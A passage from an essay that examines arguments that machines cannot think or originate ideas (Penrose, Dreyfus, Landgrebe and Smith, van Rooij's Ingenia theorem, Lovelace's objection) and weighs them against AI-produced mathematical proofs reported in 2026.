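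Some logicians think more of the argument can be saved. *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejected. It does so by reading the formulas in them as statements of arithmetic, but it still finds the argument partly inconclusive. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* presents a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but argues that this success is implausible because it depends on a pathological feature of the theory. The second argument is harder to assess than Lucas's, but nobody has made it into a convincing proof.

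Penrose regards the simpler argument as the real reason for rejecting the idea that the mind computes. He accepts that we might be using a sound procedure whose soundness we can't recognise, but he finds this far-fetched, because mathematicians can establish statements that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and this ability gave our remote ancestors no advantage. He thinks it much more likely that natural selection favoured a general, non-computational capacity for understanding.

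Selection plausibly favoured a general capacity, but that is no reason to think the capacity isn't computational. Language models learned much of their mathematics through training to predict text, without anyone designing a procedure for it. They also make the unrecognisable procedure seem less strange, because an engineer with a copy of a model's weights has a complete specification of the program and still can't prove which of its mathematical answers will be right. Gödel made a similar point to the logician Hao Wang, saying that if a computer matched our mathematical intuition, either we wouldn't know its exact specification or we wouldn't know that it worked correctly.

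If no computation can produce mathematical understanding, the brain must depend on physics that no computer can simulate, and the argument for thinking machines from physical simulation fails. Penrose looked for this physics in an undiscovered extension of quantum theory, and suggested that it acts in microtubules, which are protein tubes inside cells. The main physical objection is decoherence, in which quantum states break down through contact with their surroundings. The brain is warm and wet, so critics expect these states to disappear far too quickly to affect how neurons fire. Penrose says he has other reasons for the proposal, but without a successful argument from Gödel's theorem there is much less reason to look for non-computable physics in the brain. Even if he is right about the physics, engineers might build a machine that uses it, as Chalmers pointed out.

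### Machine proofs

Computers have been proving theorems since the 1950s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the program Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 51 theorems in Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. In 1976 a computer helped prove that four colours are enough for any map, and parts of the proof were too complex for people to check unaided. Mathematicians can now write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a program checks each step against fixed rules. By 2026, AI systems were producing new results with proofs in this form.

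These proofs are strong evidence about what machines can do in practice. Feferman pointed out in 1995 that no mathematician works by listing every possible proof. Mathematicians use heuristics and insight, and he thought that machines could not share the understanding this requires. But AI systems don't find difficult proofs that way either. A trained network generates promising steps, and the checker rejects those that fail. Whether or not this counts as understanding, machines can evidently find proofs without a person supplying the insight each time.

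These results don't refute Lucas's argument, because he never denied that machines could prove new theorems. Every proof that Lean accepts without added axioms is a proof in one formal system, and if that system is consistent, no such proof can establish its Gödel sentence. But an AI that writes Lean proofs isn't confined to that formal system. It can propose a stronger axiom and argue for it in English, as a mathematician would. Lucas would then ask for the formal system that describes the whole machine and say he could see that its Gödel sentence was true, but he would still need to know that this system was consistent.

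The limit also matters little for ordinary mathematics. Feferman reports that logicians have shown how to formalise most everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems. He also reports that all the mathematics used in science appears to need nothing stronger than a system whose consistency reduces to that of PA. A machine could therefore do all of that mathematics better than any person and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

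## The argument that human behaviour cannot be modelled or learned

Lucas and Penrose looked for one precise task that no machine could do. Another argument starts from people's everyday ability to cope with situations that nobody foresaw. If no rules or equations can describe how people do this, and no machine could learn it from data, then nobody can build a machine that behaves like a person.

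### Rules for every occasion

Turing discussed a version of this argument, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. A rule can tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault might light both at once. Another rule could cover that fault, but some other difficulty would then come up. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality. According to the objection, people who lived by a definite set of rules would be no better than machines, but there are no such rules, so people aren't machines.

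That conclusion doesn't follow, just as not being a cat doesn't stop a dog from being an animal. Turing suspected that people miss this because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is an instruction that someone can know and follow, such as "stop at red". A law of behaviour, such as Turing's example "if you pinch him he will squeak", holds whether or not anyone knows it. People may obey a complete set of such laws, and failing to find them wouldn't show that they don't exist. Turing had written a short program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number. The program was completely fixed, but he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict new ones.

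In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the point about rules to criticise AI research. He drew on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who had described how people get around a familiar world without thinking about it. Dreyfus argued that skill isn't a fast, unconscious kind of rule-following. A physicist can write a formula for how a cyclist stays upright, but the cyclist doesn't use it to balance. Each rule also applies only in some circumstances, and if recognising those circumstances took another rule, that rule would need a further one, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because they are already involved in a situation where some things matter to them and others don't.

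He criticised programs that relied on hand-written facts and rules. One was Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver, which solved puzzles by choosing steps that reduced the difference between the current state and the goal. Others played chess, translated text or answered questions in a restricted form of English. His criticism has held up well. Schank's restaurant script had the same weakness, since it didn't cover unexpected events such as the waiter fainting, and nobody ever managed to write down enough everyday knowledge to give a program a child's common sense.

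Learning from examples avoids the main objection, because nobody has to write rules telling a language model what to do about traffic lights or fainting waiters. The computer does follow exact rules, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers, so they are closer to Turing's laws of behaviour than to rules of conduct. Even if skill isn't a matter of following rules, engineers may be able to train a network to do things they couldn't have written rules for.

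Dreyfus recognised this in the 1992 edition of his book and objected instead to how networks generalise. Any finite set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may pick up one that no person would. He thought a network would need desires and a body like ours to generalise as we do. The difficulty is real, and models still make mistakes that a person wouldn't. But language models give sensible answers to most questions about everyday situations, including odd ones. Human text evidently conveys much of our sense of what is relevant, even to a system that has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no desires.

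Landgrebe and Smith revive the point about skill, arguing that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. But training data doesn't have to describe a skill. A recording of a cyclist's movements shows what the skill produces, and a robot can learn to balance by trial and error with no human data.

### Complex systems and ergodicity

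Landgrebe and Smith's main, more general argument is that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so no computer, however fast, can reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. They think nobody can construct such a model of any complex system. In their sense, a complex system evolves, its parts depend on each other and on context, energy flows through it so that it never settles into equilibrium, and it has no fixed space of possible states. A human being in a natural and social environment is such a system. They accept that partial models are possible, and give the mostly correct syntax of language models as an example, but they deny that anyone can model the behaviour of the whole system.

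The mathematical part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long enough run equals the average over all the runs that could have happened. For a quantity X that varies with time t, this means

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over a single run as the run gets longer, and E[X] on the right is the average across all possible runs. The equation roughly holds for an undisturbed bottle of water in equilibrium. Over a long enough time, any one molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so its history is a fair sample of what all the molecules do. In a non-ergodic process, what happens in one run depends on where it started and what has happened since.

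The two averages can differ sharply, as in a gamble that Landgrebe and Smith take from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, a loss of about 5 per cent a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949.

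Suppose many people start with £100 and play a hundred rounds. Their average wealth should be about £13,000, but the typical player, with fifty wins and fifty losses, has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent finish with more than they started with. A few people win enormous amounts, which raises the average, and someone who took that average as a forecast of their own wealth would probably lose nearly all of their £100.

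Training lowers a machine-learning model's average penalty on a sample of data. That average is a good estimate of the penalty on future data if both come from the same fixed probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a model receives in use will always differ in distribution from its training data. They conclude that excellent results in training and testing guarantee nothing about later performance.

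### What follows from a missing guarantee

A machine can learn some non-ergodic processes. In the gamble, the odds never change, so a program that watched enough rounds could work out the two multipliers and correctly predict that most players would lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is too simple to show that real complex systems can be modelled, but it doesn't show that they can't be, either.

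A process can be non-ergodic and still be learnable, as a bag of bent coins shows. Half the coins land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. Someone draws one coin and tosses it for ever. The average across all possible draws is 50 per cent heads, but no single coin averages 50 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. A program that had studied many earlier draws would still predict well, because it could work out from the first few tosses which type of coin had been drawn. After one head it would put the chance of another at 82 per cent, and after three heads in a row at almost 90 per cent.

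The more serious problem for machine learning is that the world may change after training, whether or not the process is ergodic. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. Suppose a model makes errors on 3 per cent of cases like those in training. If no event is more than 2 percentage points more or less likely in use than it was in training, the error rate can't exceed 5 per cent. Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical condition is only that the distributions in training and use differ, which a tiny difference would satisfy. Their conclusion depends on the much stronger claim that human situations change so much that what a machine has learned stops being useful. Although slang, laws and fashions change quickly, arithmetic, gravity and most of grammar don't.

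Even a large change in conditions only removes the guarantee that a learned system will work; it doesn't prove that the system will fail. A driver who learned in Leeds has no mathematical guarantee of coping in Naples, but may still cope well. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason not to put an untested system in charge of a power station.

People also learn from a limited past, with no guarantee that the future will resemble it. Yet Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and they call this intelligence. They are materialists, so in their view a physical system does this. Non-ergodic surroundings therefore don't prevent a physical system from behaving intelligently, and Landgrebe and Smith need some further difference between brains and computers to show that computers can't.

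They say the difference is that a computer can only run a mathematical model, whereas the brain simply reacts. But while predicting what a particular woman will say next year might require a model of her brain and everything that will happen to her, talking to her does not. Children learn to hold conversations without a detailed model of anybody's brain, and engineers might build a machine that does so too. Even if a brain can't be modelled, some other system might be able to handle the situations a brain handles.

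This also affects their three answers to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain. They note that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and say that the models of modern physics, with small exceptions, suit only artificial or highly idealised settings. Their main answer is that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. That is a strong reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle, though Chalmers would accept a much rougher copy.

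Landgrebe and Smith's remaining answer is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. A real brain can't predict everything in its environment either. If the simulation received the same sensory signals as the brain, it would respond as the brain does, so it would have the ability that Landgrebe and Smith call intelligence.

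Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger argument about the universal approximation theorems, which defenders of neural networks sometimes cite against them. George Cybenko and others proved in 1989 that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training may never find such a network. A new situation may also fall outside the range, and the right response to a situation may change, so that there is no fixed function to approximate. They accept that the theorem shows that the capacity of networks isn't the limiting factor, which leaves the question of what training can find.

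They spend much of their paper criticising benchmarks, arguing that models may have seen the answers in training and that some tests reject correct solutions. But they concede that flawed tests don't prove their thesis, since a test that overstated an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. They also predict that tests with constantly renewed material will show that machines can't handle sequences of tokens that were missing from their training data. As stated, this can't be right, because almost any long question is a new sequence, and models answer such questions every day. They also report that models get lower but measurable scores on tests that resist contamination, and by 2026 models had made large gains on ARC-AGI, a series of tests with deliberately unfamiliar tasks.

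### What kind of limit?

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they allege, and finds that a surprising number are really about learning. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that human-level language needs an internal model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. Guerzhoy points out that a large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether a network can learn one from text alone.

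| Alleged limit on human-level language | An example that Guerzhoy discusses |
|---|---|
| No Turing machine can compute it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem |
| Computing it may take far too long | Fodor on the frame problem, which includes working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone |
| Language models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | LeCun on world models |
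| Language models can't represent it | The "stochastic parrot", if it likens them to programs that look only at the last few words |
| Producing it isn't computation at all | Bender and Koller on learning meaning from form alone |

Fodor's example resembles Dreyfus's worry about relevance. Solving the frame problem exactly is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly, so a machine with human abilities wouldn't have to either.

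### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) try to prove that building a human-like system by machine learning is hopeless in practice. They accept for the sake of argument that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a machine could think in principle. They want to stop psychologists from treating AI systems as models of the mind.

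They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she has time for of situations and what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They call her task AI-by-Learning. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

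Here s is a situation that takes up to n binary digits to describe, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour chosen at random would look human, and ε(n) is a small margin above it. If people might show any of 10 behaviours out of 1,000, that chance is 1 per cent, and 1.01 per cent could be enough. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as its chance of success stays within the same kind of limit.

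Van Rooij and colleagues claim that this undemanding task is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that needs n² steps needs 10,000, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a hundred-thousandth of a second. A method whose time grows exponentially, needing 2ⁿ steps, would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

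More precisely, they claim that the task is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as filling in a giant sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. Dr Ingenia's method may rely on chance, so the argument also depends on the assumption that random choices wouldn't make these problems easy.

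The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another that is known to be hard. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. The reduction then goes as follows:

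1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her method the examples, treating each string as a situation and each digit as a behaviour.
3. Run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no short program could have done so. If it doesn't, there is almost certainly no perfect program, because her method would probably have found something better than chance.
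5. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that problem is intractable, she can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that calling AGI inevitable is a mistake, and that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like until someone tests it properly. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make the pieces and join them quickly, they would have a fast method for building the whole mind.

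Some of these conclusions go beyond the theorem even if the proof is sound. NP-hardness describes how the work grows as n increases without limit. It doesn't determine the problem size at which the work becomes impossible, so it can't by itself support a forecast about the next few decades. The theorem also measures success by resemblance to people. A machine that gave the right answer wherever people make mistakes would score badly, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that human intelligence is an upper bound.

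### Is human behaviour arbitrary?

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a more basic problem in step 2. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on examples of human behaviour. The reduction gives it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may be nothing like human behaviour, and relies on it working on those too. In their appendix, van Rooij and her co-authors require the method to succeed whatever the distribution of the data, but this changes the task from learning what people do to learning any pattern that a fast program could produce. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of those patterns are unlearnable.

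Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If situations are replaced with photographs and behaviours with labels, the same proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label the photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. These tasks are learnable because the data have a structure, and human behaviour has plenty of structure too. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess.

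A class of problems can be hard even though some problems in it are easy. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but it is easy if each condition mentions at most two variables. To show that human behaviour is unlearnable, someone would have to show that learning it is one of the hard cases.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof allows only data that a fast program could generate, rather than arbitrary data. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is too weak, because fast programs can also generate strings that no person would ever produce.

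He thinks a repaired proof would need two things. It would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to say mathematically which distributions count as human behaviour, since nobody can reduce a mathematical problem to an undefined one. It would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for example, detect the same features in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. No learner is best on every possible problem, but a repaired proof would have to rule out the possibility that one with the right bias could learn human behaviour even if a blind search never would.

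Someone might try to avoid the first requirement by finding some human behaviour that is demonstrably unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms produce answers that nobody can predict from earlier ones. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become much easier if the training data include the written working, and that if they don't, the problem may be artificial, like predicting messages in an unbreakable code from data that leave out the key. A person could have worked out the answers of Turing's number program by hand, for example, but a machine that saw only the answers couldn't have learned to predict them. Turing's point was that no human observer could either, so this failure wouldn't make the machine any less human-like.

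The objection is correct, so the main claim about AGI remains unproved. The objection doesn't show that machines can learn to behave like people, and Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Guerzhoy lists the objection as published in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal where the theorem appeared.

Children are some evidence that the task is feasible, because a child becomes a typical human being after a few years of limited and messy experience. If human thought is computation, as the paper presenting the theorem accepts, then a child's learning presumably is too, so at least one kind of learner manages the task in a reasonable time. A defender of the theorem can answer that children inherit the right biases from evolution, and that finding those biases is the hard part.

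Guerzhoy also argues that if evolution, a physical process, produced creatures that use language, and if producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in that much luck. A simpler response is to deny that producing such creatures is intractable. Evolution only had to produce creatures that survived, not match a set of examples of human behaviour. Engineers who train a system by rewarding success don't have to match human behaviour either.

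## The argument that a machine cannot exceed what people put into it

Even when a machine learns by reward, people build it, choose its training data and decide what counts as success, so it may seem that the machine can't exceed what they put into it. The usual source for this objection is Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on the Analytical Engine, a computer Babbage planned. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, and it could follow mathematical analysis, but it couldn't anticipate new truths.

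Lovelace thought the engine could find answers that nobody had worked out, as long as its users knew which operations to perform. Her main example was a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of numbers. The engine would calculate each one from the earlier ones and could continue for as long as anyone liked. She also looked at published calculations of the Moon's motion. Of about 295 quantities that several astronomers had worked out, only 101 agreed exactly. She expected the engine to eliminate errors of calculation, so it would have given better answers than the astronomers. But she denied that it could discover anything without a method that people had given it.

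### Turing's replies

Turing thought Lovelace was describing the machines she knew about. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark didn't rule out a machine that learns, and that she had no evidence of one. Because the Analytical Engine was universal, it could in principle have imitated any digital machine that did originate things.

Some critics say that a machine can never do anything new. Turing asked who could be certain that their own original work hadn't come from what they were taught, or from following well-known general principles. Others say that a machine can never surprise us. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do.

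Surprise alone is weak evidence, since a faulty boiler can surprise its owner. Turing made the better point that people expect machines to be unsurprising because of an assumption he thought common among philosophers and mathematicians, that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. People who assume this see no merit in working out the consequences. But someone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and nobody has yet worked out which first moves are best, even though the rules determine the answer. A machine that worked it out would tell us something new, even if we had given it only the rules.

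Learning also makes it harder to say that people order a machine to do what it does. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what happened inside it. This is true of language models, because engineers write the training procedure, which produces billions of weights that nobody writes. Turing also pointed out in a footnote that Lovelace never used the word "only". She wrote that the engine could do what we know how to order it to do, and later writers turned this into a limit on every machine.

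Turing was less sure that a machine could develop an idea it was given. He compared minds to nuclear reactors, then called atomic piles. A neutron that enters a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a big enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds were like the small pile, producing on average less than one new idea for each idea they received, while a few responded with a whole theory. He admitted that he had no convincing argument that a machine could do the same.

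### Can a model do better than its authors?

The modern version of the objection is about training data. A language model learns to predict what people wrote, so a perfect model would write just as people do, including their mistakes. On this view, a model can at best match the people who wrote its training data.

Even if a model could at best match the people whose writing it learned from, that wouldn't support the upper-bound claim. None of them knows everything the others know, so a model that matched each of them in their own subject would know far more than any one person.

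Predicting a text can also be harder than writing it, as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has pointed out. Suppose a web page gives a very large number followed by its two prime factors. The author only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the number first can't predict the factors reliably unless it can factorise the number, which is much harder. No current model can do this if the number is large enough, but the example shows that training to predict human text keeps rewarding improvement after the model is as capable as the author.

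A model can also beat its sources by averaging out their errors. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Someone who follows the majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any single adviser. With hundreds of advisers like these, the majority would almost never be wrong.

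Errors that the advisers share don't cancel. If all three learned everything from the same faulty textbook, they would make the same mistakes and the majority would be right only 70 per cent of the time. In a less extreme case, a fifth of the questions mislead every adviser, and on the rest each adviser is independently right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of three is right about 76.6 per cent of the time, and adding more advisers could not raise that above 80 per cent.

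Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the effect with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained neural networks to predict moves in games between fairly weak players. One network learned only from players rated up to 1,000, and another from players rated up to 1,300. Both played at about 1,500 when they nearly always chose the move to which they assigned the highest probability. This was a clear improvement on even the best players in the data, since a player with a 200-point advantage should score about three points out of four. Different players make different blunders, so the most popular move in a position is often better than the move a typical player would choose. A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, gained little. The researchers attributed this to less variety in its data.

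Averaging can't explain a discovery, though. A vote chooses among answers that somebody has already proposed and favours the common ones, so it would have rejected many of the best ideas in science when they were new.

### Searching, checking and reward

A machine can find an answer that nobody gave it if it can check whether a candidate is correct. One of Turing's examples is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. A machine can try 51, then 52, and so on until it reaches 81, which is the square of 8 + 1. The programmer has to know how to check a candidate but doesn't have to know the solution.

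Harder problems have far too many candidates to try, so the machine also needs to make good guesses. AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned to do this for the board game Go without seeing any human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, the program explored the most promising suggestions several moves ahead, so the move it chose was usually better than the network's first guess. Training then adjusted the network to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search had chosen. This improved the network's guesses, which improved the next search.

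After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero played a hundred games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and won them all. People had supplied the rules and the learning method but no examples of good play, so the quality of human data couldn't limit the program. But the rules of Go determine who has won every game, and few questions outside games and mathematics can be settled so clearly.

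Reward training applies a similar idea to language models when a program can check their answers. In 2025 researchers disagreed about whether this adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues found that trained models solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but fewer when each had hundreds. This suggested that training had made the models more consistent without teaching them anything new. Liu and colleagues at Nvidia challenged this later that year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer on more varied tasks, and it solved some puzzles that the original had failed on every attempt.

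The difference between reliability and ability matters less on long problems. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and a model has an independent 50 per cent chance of getting each one right. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If training raises the chance for each step to 95 per cent, it will succeed in about 36 per cent of attempts. The training has taught the model no new steps, but it can now regularly finish a proof that it would almost never have finished before. So even if Yue and colleagues were right about the models they tested, models trained this way might still make discoveries.

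### Mathematical discoveries in 2026

Willison (2025) quotes Scott Aaronson's September 2025 account of asking GPT-5 for help with a step in his research. The model's first answer was plausible but wrong. Aaronson, who did the checking himself, explained why, and the model's suggestions improved over several rounds. He thought it could help an expert who was stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper that was correct and good.

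A year later machines were doing much more. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The model's proof was that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

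OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what people contributed. Staff chose the problems after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven prize problems. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of AI agents, which could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used a coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, with about 10,000 agents working at once, reached a proof 88 hours after the effort began. By this account, people managed the work, but the mathematical ideas came from the agents. One solution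 led to another, as in Turing's larger pile, though people passed it between groups.

Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, questioned where the ideas came from. He and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on a version of the Euler problem with an outside force, and had kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI said that its staff and agents hadn't seen this work before its release, but at first it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts couldn't have influenced the system. Outsiders can't verify that without access to the training data. But the pair had solved a different problem, so even if their drafts influenced the model, they could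 have given it only a method, not the finished proof.

The proof has held up so far. OpenAI released it as a written paper and in Lean, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled", but it is not rushing its review. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have proved the harder version, which has no outside force. Nobody else can fully check their proof until they release a file of numerical data.

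On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI said that nearly all of the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. If so, people had little chance to steer the work. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said people should treat this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. Many of the manuscripts have Lean proofs, which can show that a result is correct but not how much help the model had. Mathematicians still had to assess the others when OpenAI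 released them.

Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the model proved that the theory is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the proof accepted it on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version stated the right problem. They don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't published by then.

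This result gives the objection its best support, because the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten Balabans would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that view, the machine mostly supplied labour for a programme that a person had designed. But it completed a proof that no person had completed in about forty years.

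### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2018 Koellner could still use the Riemann hypothesis as an example of an open question. It concerns the zeta function, a formula connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is that every input for which the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from a well-understood series. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read.

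Lean checks that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but somebody also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The community that maintains Lean and its library of mathematics did both within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, and that two independent tools found its theorem identical to the library's statement of the hypothesis. Several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. A persuasive but invalid argument might fool a language model, but it wouldn't fool these programs. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

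Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps. He wasn't yet an expert in those parts, and warned that his summary of them might make no sense.

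This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a machine can't exceed what people put into it. Alpöge can't have supplied steps that he doesn't understand. Claude had learned from other people's mathematics, and some of the steps may resemble things they wrote, but none of those people had a proof. The result doesn't show that Claude understood what it was doing.

Outside mathematics it is often harder to tell what a machine contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for years and shared its findings with the model. If so, Claude may have done useful analysis, but the example is poor evidence that it found something its users didn't know. The same question about who contributed what arises when a student announces a result that a supervisor has been discussing for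 years.

### What counts as originating something?

The objection works only if people can meet its standard of originality. If originating something means making it without drawing on anyone else's work, nobody has ever done it. Alpöge learned mathematics from teachers and books, and began with a problem Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859.

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who defend Lovelace, proposed a test that a machine passes only if its designers can't explain how it produced its output. This makes originality depend on what the designers know. If researchers learned to trace every step of a model's reasoning, its proofs would stop counting as original, even though neither the model nor the proofs had changed. We don't judge people this way. If a neuroscientist explained exactly how a composer's brain produced a symphony, the composer would still have written it.

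Another argument is that the proof already existed and only had to be found. The number theorist Frank Calegari borrows the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In Calegari's view, Alpöge took the volume with the proof off the shelf, without claiming to have written it in the traditional sense. But that library also holds every proof that people have written. Almost all its books are nonsense, and finding the right one is the difficult part for a person too. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland's check found that the Riemann proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Every theorem follows from its axioms, so if that made a proof unoriginal, no mathematician's proof would be original either.

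A fairer standard is that someone originates a result if it is new, nobody else supplied the decisive ideas, and they found it by more than luck. On the evidence so far, machines have met this standard in mathematics. The Riemann proof is a joint achievement, as much human research is. According to OpenAI, its agents did even more of the work on Navier–Stokes.

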